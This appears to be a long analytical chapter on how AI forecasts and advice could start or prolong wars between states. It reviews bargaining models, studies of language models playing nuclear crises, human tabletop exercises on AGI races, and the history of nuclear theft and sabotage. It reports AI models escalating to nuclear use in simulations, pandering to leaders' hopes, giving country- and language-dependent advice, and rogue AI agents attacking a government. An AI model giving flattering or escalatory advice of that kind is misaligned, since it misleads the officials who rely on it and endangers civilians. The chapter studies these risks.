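Claims made by people are already hard to judge, such as Chinese claims that an AI would leave an enemy submarine a 5 per cent chance of survival. As AI improves, leaders will get more of their estimates from AI systems. Two governments may then get different estimates, or get the same one and disagree about whether to believe it. Such disagreements could start or prolong a war even if nobody tried to steal the AI or stop its development.

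### What governments might disagree about

Rival governments might disagree about what a system can do. Suppose American leaders believe their AI can find China's missile submarines, and Chinese leaders believe it can't. The Americans may then make demands that the Chinese see no reason to meet. In the 2025 collection by Perry World House and RAND, the political scientist Sarah Kreps points out that most progress in AI lies in datasets, private code and computer clusters, which outsiders can't easily assess. Once a war has begun, the losing side might refuse to settle because it expects its AI to produce a better weapon within months.

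States might agree that an AI is generally capable but disagree about whether a particular forecast is correct. If the AI predicts that a blockade will force a government to give in within 60 days, its record on other questions doesn't settle whether this forecast is right, because few past blockades resemble this one. The state considering the blockade may start a conflict because of the forecast. If the government hasn't given in after 60 days, a revised forecast of 30 more could prolong the conflict.

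Governments may doubt whose interests an AI serves, even if it is accurate. China might reject a border proposed by an American-made AI because it suspected that the makers had trained it to favor American interests. Such suspicions have some basis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation based on UN Security Council records in which AI models generally favored Western countries and were biased against Russia. A government might also distrust its own AI if it feared that an enemy had tampered with it. It might then ignore a correct warning, or reject a correct report that the enemy was keeping a ceasefire.

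Finally, people may disagree about who is allowed to act on an AI's output. One country might allow a regional commander to fire when an AI reports an attack, while its rival assumes that only the president can give the order. The rival could then hold a military exercise it considers safe and provoke an immediate response. During a truce, a commander with this authority could restart the fighting after a single false report, whatever the government wanted.

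### Two forecasts of 70 per cent

In the earlier bargaining example, the stake was worth 100 and war would cost each state 10. The two states could find no acceptable division because each expected a 70 per cent chance of winning. Suppose each state got this forecast from its own AI. The two chances add up to 140 per cent, when they should add up to 100.

The extra 40 points are the governments' excess optimism. To see when they can still make a deal, call their estimates of their own chances p₁ and p₂, and their costs of war c₁ and c₂. The first government needs a share of at least 100p₁ − c₁, and the second needs at least 100p₂ − c₂. A bargain can satisfy both only if these shares add up to 100 or less, which means:

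c₁ + c₂ ≥ 100(p₁ + p₂ − 1)

If each side's forecast gives it a 70 per cent chance of winning, the right-hand side is 40, so the two sides can agree on a division only if their combined losses from war would be at least 40. If each side would lose 25, each would accept 45, and any division that gave both sides between 45 and 55 would work. If each would lose only 10, each would insist on at least 60, and no division could give both sides that much.

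Nuclear weapons make the required total much easier to reach. If retaliation would add 300 to each side's costs, as in the earlier model of preventive war, a 3.3 per cent chance of it would raise each side's expected costs from 10 to 20. But this protection disappears if the AIs also forecast that a first strike would prevent retaliation.

Both AIs could make this mistake honestly, because each would have information about its own side's secret weapons but not all of the enemy's. The AIs might also tell leaders what they want to hear. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the Perry World House and RAND collection, observes that current AI systems readily pander to human biases. A president who asked how to win, rather than whether to fight, could get an overly hopeful answer.

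If the two AIs were equally good, the governments could compare forecasts and both move towards 50 per cent. But they would still have the incentive to lie that Fearon described, and either could claim 70 per cent whatever its AI had forecast.

Fighting would eventually expose the error. If both forecasts fell by two points a month while the expected costs of further fighting stayed at 10 each, the states could make a deal after five months, when each expected a 60 per cent chance of winning. The war would last longer if each AI explained away its side's defeats. Rendall and colleagues expect the danger of miscalculation to be especially high in a crisis, when leaders must interpret huge amounts of AI-generated data under time pressure. They add that AGI could make matters worse by enabling large-scale deception and propaganda, including by third parties.

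### The case that better AI would reduce disagreement

Kreps argues in "Racing Toward Clarity", her chapter of the collection, that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, when governments are deeply uncertain about each other's capabilities and intentions, and about what would provoke a response. Her precedent is the early nuclear age, between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were uncertain about each other and went through repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that a fast and fairly open move to AGI could be safer than a slow and secretive one.

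Kreps expects AGI to help by making better predictions. A government could use it to simulate the economic damage that sanctions would do to its own country, the domestic effects of a blockade, or the chance that a fight between allies of the great powers would spread. Leaders often misread how a rival will interpret their actions, and a simulation that both sides used could reduce these mistakes. Kreps thinks the uniformity that people complain AI brings to art and journalism would be a virtue here, since even partial agreement about the likely consequences of an action gives diplomats something to work from.

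Under her plan, governments and companies would build their own simulators rather than share a single world AI under the United Nations, which she considers implausible. They would voluntarily adopt common methods for testing the simulators, choosing assumptions and presenting results. They could keep their code and training data private, but would reveal enough for others to follow their progress, such as test results and the amount of computing power they used.

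Kreps acknowledges that a state could be at a disadvantage if it revealed its progress while its rival hid its own, and that China might think secrecy gave it an edge in modelling crises. Governments might also treat a shared system's output as neutral truth and so spread its mistakes, and errors could accumulate over several steps of a decision. Her remedies include tracking computing power, auditing hardware and agreeing in advance what to do when a system fails.

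Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous, because companies and countries in a race cut corners on safety and security. He reports that leading AI companies now give outside testers a few days to a few weeks with a model before its release, whereas companies used to hold some models back for many months. Competition is partly responsible for this change. A race could therefore produce forecasting systems that nobody has tested properly.

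Accurate forecasts could also make some wars more likely. In the earlier model, a state that was falling behind would attack only if it was at least 59 per cent sure that its rival's AGI would nearly eliminate its chance of winning a later war. Few governments would be that sure today, but an AI they trusted might convince them. Better forecasting could prevent wars that happen because both sides expect to win, but not wars caused by a commitment problem.

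### Trusting the other side's machine

A government would have little reason to trust a forecast from its rival's AI. The rival could train the system to exaggerate, word the question to get the desired answer, or run it a hundred times and publish the most favorable result. A good public record wouldn't be enough, because a system could be accurate about elections and oil prices but biased about the war in question. A forecast that hurt its owner's bargaining position would be more believable, but owners would rarely publish one.

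An AI that both sides had inspected could solve part of this problem. The governments might examine its training together and run it on hardware that neither controlled alone. Each would enter its military secrets privately, and the machine would return only a probability. The governments would have to agree beforehand on the exact question and the number of runs, so that neither could choose the answer it liked.

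But each government could enter false information. A state with 100 hidden missiles that claimed to have 200 would get a more favorable forecast and a better deal. Inspectors could check the claim only by seeing the missiles, and what they saw might help the rival state destroy the missiles later. A state could also work out what its rival had entered by repeatedly making small changes to its own inputs and watching how the probability changed.

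A joint system would be more useful for questions on which neither side has decisive secrets, such as how sanctions would affect food prices or whether satellite pictures show a breach of an arms control agreement. It could help without fully persuading either government. Suppose each government's own AI gives it a 70 per cent chance of winning a war, while the joint system gives one state 55 per cent and the other 45. If each government adopts the midpoint between its two forecasts, their estimates become 62.5 and 57.5 per cent. The amount by which these estimates together exceed 100 per cent has fallen from 40 points to 20, so war costs of 10 points each are just enough to make a deal possible.

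The gap between the two governments' estimates would fall to 20 whatever the joint forecast was, because both would move towards the same figure. This supports Kreps's claim that even partial agreement helps. However, a badly wrong forecast could lead to a settlement that the stronger side soon regretted. Both governments would also have to give the joint system substantial weight, and they would be least willing to do that in a crisis.

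### Crises played by language models

Experiments with language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, give some idea of what advice leaders might get. In an early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), copies of one model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, they chose from 27 actions ranging from trade negotiations to nuclear attack. The researchers ran the simulation with five models and three starting situations. All five models escalated, often suddenly, and most did so even when the simulation began without a conflict. In rare cases, models used nuclear weapons.

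In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models in a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games lasting 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

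At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. Full nuclear war happened only three times, twice because the simulation randomly made a model's chosen action more extreme. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and attacks made opponents de-escalate only 25 per cent of the time.

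The models' forecasts of each other bear on the dispute over machine advice. They were fairly accurate in games without a deadline, where GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models. In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive and won six of eight, and its opponents often failed to predict the change. In one game, Claude was close to victory on the eleventh of 12 turns and took an earlier empty threat as a sign that GPT-5.2 was losing its nerve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. An AI adviser could similarly build a good record in ordinary times and then misjudge a rival that thought time was running out.

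The game's rules encouraged some of this behaviour. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the difference, so a concession would have lost ground automatically, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. The models were also playing characters, one of whom was a dramatic leader with a high tolerance for risk. Payne replies that each model played both characters and behaved much the same as either. That is evidence of real differences between the models, but it doesn't show how often any of them would recommend nuclear weapons under other rules. The deadlines also came with particular stories, such as a threat to the regime's survival, so the time limit may not explain the whole change.

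Later studies have tested parts of these findings with different designs, but none is a replication. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, had four models play 320 games in which each side repeatedly chose to attack or do nothing. A side did best by attacking an opponent that did nothing, but mutual peace was better for both than mutual attack. When two players did not know when the game would end, 65 per cent of games ended in war. Allowing the players to exchange messages reduced this to 42.5 per cent, and adding a third player raised it to 81.3 per cent. When the players knew that the game would last exactly ten rounds, every game ended in war.

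The drop in wars after adding messages modestly supports the view that communication reduces conflict. But communication also carried a danger, since most of the remaining wars began with one side attacking while the other held back. The result for games with a known end is less informative because textbook game theory predicts it, and the models were probably trained on those textbooks. Chupilkin presents the games as a way to explore theories and warns against applying the results directly to states.

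Jensen and colleagues, from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, ran the largest of the newer studies. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country the model was advising, and asked every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers about escalating a crisis, but chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of these questions. On 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

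The answers also depended on the country. Across the models, 31 per cent of answers for North Korea involved a nuclear threat or nuclear use, compared with 10 per cent for the United States. This may reflect differences in the countries' nuclear policies rather than bias. For example, a quarter of the answers that Jensen and colleagues examined for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Either way, two governments could consult the same model about the same crisis and get different advice.

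Two sides consulting the same AI might also get different advice if they used different languages. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a nuclear-armed state on its final move against an opponent with only conventional forces. A launch guaranteed victory, and the instructions included no moral concerns. In a version where the state was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese, with 30 runs in each language. Given an English prompt, it launched 93 per cent of the time when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. The study didn't test Chinese or Russian, but two sides using a jointly inspected AI would need to agree on the language as well as the question.

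GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, and its behaviour differed enormously.

| What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it used nuclear weapons |
|---|---|
| Answer one multiple-choice question about a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Play a long crisis game with no deadline | 17% of games |
| Play a crisis game with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Choose a final move against an opponent without nuclear weapons | 93–100% of runs |

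Part of the difference arises because a long game offers many chances to use a weapon and a single question offers only one. A government could not use any one of these percentages to predict how GPT-5.2 would behave as an adviser in a real crisis. They show that the rules, the deadline and the available choices matter at least as much as the model.

People can also change a model's behaviour on purpose. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with one small model, Mistral-7B. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent, and reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by up to 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict such systems are premature, but they didn't measure whether the imaginary countries still achieved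 their aims. If a simple instruction can make a model more cautious, a minister could probably use another to make it more aggressive, and a rival would have no way of knowing which instruction the model had received.

### Comparing the models with people

We can learn about real leaders from these simulations only if we know that models and people choose alike. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China. The models and the experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended on whether the researchers had them write out a discussion among the players or just state what the team would do. The models also failed to reflect the backgrounds and preferences of individual players, which matters because a war may depend on the character of one president.

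*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with six newer models, using four exercises that students at American universities had already played, on the Arctic, Taiwan, the Middle East and a wildfire. The models chose the same action as the students between 25 and 54 per cent of the time in the first round, and between 16 and 33 per cent in the second, which only three of the exercises had. Each decision had three to six options, so choosing at random would have matched the students about 17 to 33 per cent of the time, close to what the models managed in the second round.

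The students weren't officials and may not have made better choices, and they made only 63 decisions in the first round and 45 in the second. But models that can't predict students' choices two rounds into an exercise are a poor substitute for a cabinet once a war is under way. It would also be a mistake to assume that AI advice is always more warlike than human advice, because the models in this study mostly justified their choices in terms of cooperation and reducing risk, unlike the ruthless players in Payne's games.

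### When people follow machine advice

An AI's forecast can contribute to a war only if leaders give it some weight. In the example with two forecasts of 70 per cent, suppose both governments would have estimated their chances at 50 per cent without AI. If they gave the AI forecasts less than half the weight, their estimates would stay below 60 per cent and a bargain would remain possible. If they gave them more than half, war costs of 10 each would no longer be enough to prevent a war.

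Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied this kind of trust in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task in a security setting, with help from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its help. Those with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, a tendency that levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If leaders are similar, the riskiest may be those who have used AI enough to be impressed by it but not enough to have seen it fail. But the participants were members of the public doing a simple task, while a president would have advisers with competing views and far more to lose.

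Rivera and colleagues worry that officials overwhelmed by information will come to approve an AI's proposals with little thought, so that the AI makes the decisions in practice even if the law reserves them for people. They cite earlier research by Emery in which heavily computerised wargames were more likely to lead to nuclear use. This may be because the computers gave too little weight to non-material losses and players felt less responsible for what happened.

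A government might even benefit if others believed it had given up control. Payne describes survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when backed by automated systems, because these reduce human control. Leaders could therefore exaggerate their AI's authority, leaving rivals unsure whether to believe them.

The simulations leave out most of this, because models made all the decisions in them. Jensen and colleagues call for research on whether the models' tendencies change the outcome when people make the decisions. A useful test would give two teams of officials conflicting AI forecasts of the same war, let each see the other's, and record whether they could still agree on a settlement.

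## Exercises in which people play out the contest

In a tabletop exercise, people take the roles of officials or company heads and work through an invented crisis, usually in a few hours. A facilitator describes the situation, the players decide what to do, and the facilitator tells them what happens next. Some exercises have opposing teams and rules for deciding who succeeds, which makes them a kind of wargame. Organisers have run exercises about advanced AI since at least 2020. In these, people make the decisions that language models made in the simulations above.

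Exercises are good at revealing options nobody had considered, facts that decision-makers turn out to need, and ways two teams can misread each other. We can't use them to estimate how likely a war is. The organisers decide which crisis to stage, so an exercise that opens with China about to build AGI is no evidence that China will try to build it. They also choose the players and write the rules, and both affect the outcome.

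*Wargames as Data* (2023) uses Island Intercept, a game about cyberattacks, as an example of how rules affect play. Players represent the United States and China in a crisis that begins over Taiwan. They choose from a limited set of cyber capabilities described on cards, and an umpire rolls dice to move the game forward. Using real countries makes the game more realistic, and limiting the choices makes it easier to play, but the card descriptions may influence players in ways that wouldn't carry over to a real crisis. *Wargames as Data* recommends combining such a game with a survey experiment, in which researchers can ask many people the same question and change one detail at a time.

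### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is the longest-running game about an AI race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 games played over four years. Teams play governments and AI companies in the United States and China. They invest in research, which gives them new capabilities and actions, and can also build up soft power, hard power (military strength) and cyber power.

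Theft was very common. A team with much more cyber power than its rivals could steal research secrets from other companies or states, and the game treats these secrets much like model weights. Cyber power mattered most when it let teams steal, and they seldom won through it alone.

When a theft succeeded at the very end of a game, it immediately changed who was ahead and often destabilised the game. The teams sometimes escalated rapidly to cyber or military attacks, but at other times the American and Chinese sides started negotiating. A leader that has just lost its advantage may fight to regain it or decide that a deal is now the best it can get.

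In "quite a few games", the team in second place also turned to military conflict when it saw that it was losing the race. Burdette and Demelash thought this kind of attack less likely than one by a state protecting a monopoly. The games don't refute their view, because players in a game about transformative AI can be almost certain that the designers have made the technology work, while a real government would first have to believe that it would work.

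The games also included crises over Taiwan, the use of nuclear weapons, and agreements that teams made and then broke. Teams may have broken agreements partly because a game has to end, and no one can punish a team that cheats on the last turn. In Abraham and colleagues' model, cheating also became harder to deter as AGI drew near. A real government has no last turn, but it might act as if it did if it thought a rival's superintelligence would settle everything.

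Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that a state's build-up of hard power could be less destabilising than a build-up of cyber power, though they don't present this as a measured effect. A plausible reason is that a rival can see new ships and missiles and respond over several turns, but may learn of a cyber advantage only after its research has been stolen. If this holds outside the game, an AI that is mainly useful for hacking could cause more trouble between governments than one that designs better tanks.

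Teams playing Chinese companies usually helped their government when it asked, while teams playing American companies were less willing to help theirs. Players may have been acting out their own ideas about China, so this is weak evidence about how real Chinese companies would behave.

The paper draws on the experiences of the people who ran the games, and "quite a few" could mean six games or sixteen. Facilitators are also more likely to remember a nuclear war than routine diplomacy. A bigger problem is that soft power, hard power and cyber power are all win conditions. A real government might be happy to end the decade no more powerful than it started, as long as it was safe, but a team with that aim would meet none of the three conditions. The rules therefore push players to accumulate power, which makes rivals nervous.

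### Advising an American president

In RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, run on a platform called Infinite Potential, players form a simulated Principals Committee, the group of senior officials who advise the US President on national security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The players work out what a crisis means for the country, discuss courses of action prepared by imaginary staff, and recommend one to the President. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* has run hundreds of simulations, intended for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners, among others.

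*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to the contest over AGI, which RAND ran six times. The players first learn from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has approved a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asks the government for direct support because its AI has passed a performance threshold that the company says represents AGI.

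Players spent much of the discussion on how to help American companies go faster. They often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation, and suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They also had to decide whether to believe China's timetable and the American company's claim to have reached AGI. Many wanted the government to be able to check such technical claims quickly and judge whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage.

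Players' recommendations on China depended largely on whether they thought AGI brought a first-mover advantage. Those who did favored a more aggressive response, including measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage in exchange for an entente, a friendly understanding with China.

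This fits Katzke and Futerman's argument that belief in a decisive advantage makes an attack look rational. But the players already held these beliefs before the exercise, so it shows only that the beliefs and the recommendations were correlated, not that one caused the other. Someone who already distrusted China might have favored tough measures anyway and used the idea of a first-mover advantage to justify them.

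In Cyber Surprise, a scenario that RAND reported on in March 2026, China has the model that matters. The American players, in the weaker position, favored stealing or disrupting it, the two responses that American planners would most fear from China if the positions were reversed. This is some support for the prediction behind MAIM that states will sabotage AI projects that threaten them.

As Mueller noted about Chinese spying on American laboratories, sabotage can end theft. A committee can list both options when it advises the President, but the agency that carries out the advice may have to choose between them.

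None of these exercises can show whether the recommendations would lead to war. The players all advise the same president, so no Chinese team decides whether to retaliate. In Two Moonshots, the second turn brings news from an American company whatever the committee recommended about China, so an official could recommend a risky action and never see a response to it. In Intelligence Rising, the other side can retaliate, which may be why the facilitators have so many stories of escalation.

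Two Moonshots also identifies a check on rash decisions that a game easily leaves out, because players can agree on a bold plan within hours. Players who favored the most aggressive measures recognized that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures to carry them out. Lawyers, budget officials, allies and members of Congress would normally get involved, and some of them would object.

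In another scenario, Robot Insurgency, nobody controls the AI. In the *Infinite Potential* report on it, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs in which the committee faced a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A government hit by such an attack might wrongly blame a foreign state, which is the attribution problem that critics of MAIM raised.

### The exercises behind *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, the best-known AI scenario, also drew partly on tabletop exercises. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published it in April 2025, after roughly 25 such exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It tells one story month by month, with two alternative endings.

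In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of its best model. The American president responds with cyberattacks on China's main AI project, but they do little damage because China has already cut the project's machines off from the internet. Both countries move military forces towards Taiwan. The theft narrows the American lead, but China remains behind because it has fewer chips to run the model on. The story has two endings. AI kills humanity in one of them, but neither includes a major war between the two countries.

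In the story, theft leads to sabotage and military threats, but both sides stop short of fighting. A simple model of preventive war leaves out this path. The story doesn't show how likely the path is, because a version in which the forces around Taiwan started shooting would have been just as consistent with 25 exercises that ended in various ways.

Some readers have complained that Alexander's fame gave a scenario with an American viewpoint more weight than other plausible futures. The same problem arises when Americans play China in an exercise. They may play it too cautiously because they know the American position better and can more easily think of good moves for it. If their China gave up too easily, the exercise would make racing look safer than it is.

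Exercises can also start from assumptions that make peace easier. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, has run games in which the American government is unusually alarmed about AI and leads an international agreement to pause. Such a game can show how a pause might break down, but it skips the difficult step of getting two governments that distrust each other to agree to a pause.

### How much the number of runs can tell us

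People sometimes treat repeated exercises as a series of experiments, but even if that is valid, most of the series are too short to rule much out. The table shows how common an outcome, such as a nuclear attack, could still be in further games of the same kind if it never happened in any run so far. At the rates in the last column, there would be a 5 per cent chance of it never appearing in those runs.

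| Exercise | Runs | How common an unseen outcome could still be |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 53% of games |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | 39% of games |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | 26% of games |
| *AI 2027* exercises | about 25 | about 11% of games |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | 7% of games |

Viral Uplift, another scenario in the Day After AGI series, is about a pandemic caused by an AI-designed virus. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report that its ten runs involved 119 participants, about 12 in each. The large number of participants doesn't do much to make up for the small number of runs, because a committee makes one recommendation however many members it has.

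The figures also assume that every run used the same rules and that no run affected the next, and they apply only to the game. If nuclear weapons never appeared in 1,000 runs of Two Moonshots, we would learn that players advising an American president in that scenario very rarely recommend using them, but almost nothing about what a Chinese president would do after finding out that America was about to get AGI.

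### Who played

Serving officials know which options their governments would consider, and RAND has been able to recruit them for two sets of exercises, though neither was about control of an AGI. The participants in Viral Uplift included senior government officials, analysts and technical experts. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials who played cabinet ministers in a simulated AI crisis.

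Players who have chosen to spend a day on AGI may take it more seriously than the average minister does. If belief in a first-mover advantage makes people recommend aggressive measures, a group with more believers than a real cabinet will recommend them too often. Players could also be less aggressive than a real cabinet, since they may have thought more about AI escaping human control, and in Two Moonshots that concern made players want a deal with China.

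### How much advantage the designers assumed

According to Katzke and Futerman, superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it produced a sudden leap in military power and undermined nuclear deterrence, neither of which is certain outside a game.

A designer can build both conditions into a game with a single rule that the first team to reach some level of AI wins and the game ends. The team in second place then has a strong reason to attack before that happens, so all we can learn from its attack is that players understand the rules. Intelligence Rising is less crude because a team can also win through diplomatic or military strength, but its players still know that powerful AI is coming.

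Two Moonshots leaves its players more uncertain than Intelligence Rising does. The American company claims to have built AGI, but nobody tells the players whether it has or what AGI would let its owner do. The players disagreed, as real officials probably would. This design is more useful for studying whether a government would risk an attack. Intelligence Rising is better for studying what might happen once several governments had been convinced.

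### Playing without real stakes

Nobody dies in an exercise, so players might start wars too readily. In the example from the model of preventive war, the laggard does better to attack if its war costs are below 0.265 of the disputed stake. If a real war would cost it 0.3, a real government should keep the peace, but a player who felt only half of that loss would act as if the cost were 0.15 and attack.

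This assumes that the player cares about the stake as much as a real leader would. If the player felt everything half as strongly, including the loss of the country's future, the decision would be the same as the government's, because in the model it depends on the costs of war relative to the value of what the two sides are fighting over. The bias depends on which losses feel least real. In a game with a winner, players want to win, but they lose nothing when a simulated city burns, so they will probably escalate too often.

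Discussion exercises among senior officials may produce fewer recommendations to use force than a real crisis would. The discussions have no winner, but a participant who recommends bombing a Chinese data centre may look reckless to colleagues whose good opinion matters afterwards. Participants also don't feel the fear that might drive a real leader who believed that the country had months left.

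The findings about theft seem less affected by these problems than the findings about war. Theft was common in a competitive game where rivals could hit back, and players in Cyber Surprise favored acquiring a rival's model even though they had no game to win. Theft also kills few people, so a player who ignores simulated deaths has little reason to overuse it. Players' readiness to steal is therefore the most believable result of the exercises. The military attacks in Intelligence Rising are better evidence of how a race might go wrong than of how often it would.

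Organisers could learn more about the causes of escalation by changing one thing at a time. RAND's Breakwater simulation (April 2026) takes a step toward this by varying beliefs about when AGI will arrive. In Two Moonshots, players' recommendations also depended on how much time they thought they had, but each player arrived with an opinion on that. If organisers assign timelines to groups at random, a difference in how the groups behave is more likely to come from the timeline than from the players' personalities. Organisers could test belief in a decisive advantage the same way, by having the teams' experts tell some teams that a rival's AGI could defeat nuclear deterrence and tell others that it couldn't.

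## The historical record of stealing or stopping a rival's decisive technology

Players in an exercise can recommend theft or bombing without facing the consequences. The closest record of what real governments do comes from nuclear weapons programmes. Like general AI, the atomic bomb was expected to give great power to whoever built it first, and rivals had years to steal it or stop it. Some did, but more drew up plans they never carried out.

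### Copying the bomb

The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The most useful was the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who passed on the design of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy of it. By most estimates, the spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years.

Even with stolen designs, the Soviet Union needed a large industry to build an atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had needed about 130,000 workers. The Soviets still had to find uranium, build reactors and make plutonium, and they did not finish until four years after Hiroshima.

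Washington learned the full extent of the theft too late to answer it with force. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, five months after the Soviet test. Nobody died in the theft itself, though the United States later executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, two other members of the Soviet spy network. No war followed directly. Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, and having the bomb may have made him bolder, but so may the communist victory in China the year before.

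Another theft had longer consequences. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan took designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from the Netherlands, where he worked for an enrichment contractor. Pakistan used them to build its plant at Kahuta, and Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. India came close to bombing Kahuta, and the centrifuges that Iran built from these designs also became a target. Neither theft started a war at the time, but Khan's led to programmes that other states later wanted to attack.

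### Two decisions not to attack

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic weapons. Burdette and Demelash think the owner of an AGI would be most tempted to attack while it held a similar monopoly. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, argued soon after the war that a truly ruthless America would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons. President Truman rejected preventive war, and the Soviet programme went ahead without being bombed. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, some members of the American elite were still calling for strikes in the 1950s, when the Soviet Union already had the bomb.

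Truman also had practical reasons for restraint. In 1948 the United States had only about 50 atomic bombs and did not know where all the Soviet plants were. The Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response. The CIA also thought there was more time. In July 1949 it judged that the first Soviet test would most probably come in mid-1953, four years later than it actually happened.

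One monopolist that held back suggests that a monopoly is not enough to prompt an attack, though a single case doesn't refute Burdette and Demelash. The owner must also be able to find the rival's programme and destroy it without suffering unbearable losses.

President Kennedy considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Fuhrmann reports that the options included tactical nuclear weapons and sabotage by agents from Taiwan. Kennedy feared that China's ideology and form of government would make it more aggressive once it had the bomb (Fuhrmann and Kreps, *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, 2012). The United States did not attack, because officials judged that the military consequences would be too severe. Nobody was killed, the programme was not delayed, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. China has never used a nuclear weapon in war, perhaps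 partly because other countries' arsenals have deterred it.

### Osirak and al-Kibar

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said afterwards that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and used them to destroy Israel. Iraq, which was already at war with Iran, did not start a war with Israel over the raid.

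The raid on Osirak destroyed the reactor, but it may not have delayed an Iraqi bomb at all. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, writing in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011), cites evidence that Iraq intended Osirak to teach its scientists skills they would need if the country later acquired a more suitable reactor, not to make plutonium for weapons. The attack led Iraq to pursue nuclear weapons with much more focus and determination, and it was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the effort. But Fuhrmann and Kreps point out that France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme after the raid. If Osirak had survived, Iraq might have found a slower but less alarming route to the bomb, so nobody can say with confidence by how many years the raid delayed or hastened it.

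Israel's attack on Syria in September 2007 seems to have been more successful. Its aircraft heavily damaged a reactor at al-Kibar that North Korea was helping to build and that had not yet started operating. Syria bulldozed the remains and is not known to have built another. There is no confirmed death toll. Syria did not retaliate, and few foreign leaders condemned the raid.

Israel had first asked the United States to do the bombing. President George W. Bush refused because he expected an unannounced attack on a sovereign country to cause "severe blowback". He was wrong about this attack, but the reaction was probably quiet partly because Syria did not say what it had been building.

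### From Stuxnet to war with Iran

Stuxnet was malicious software that made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed nothing unusual. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have created it, and it is the obvious model for the covert sabotage that MAIM relies on. It wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009. Estimates of how long it delayed Iran's nuclear program range from a few months to about two years. The software killed nobody and started no war, though Iran went on to build up its own cyber forces. The wider covert campaign did kill people, as assassins murdered several Iranian nuclear scientists over roughly the same period.

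In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought that an open attack on Iran was less likely than the news coverage implied, because Iran had not fought a war directly against Israel or the United States. Iran had also spread its nuclear programme over many sites, some perhaps secret, and had the experts to rebuild. Their forecast held until 2025. Israel and Iran had begun firing missiles at each other's territory in 2024, and on 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, military targets and commanders. On 22 June American aircraft and missiles hit Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

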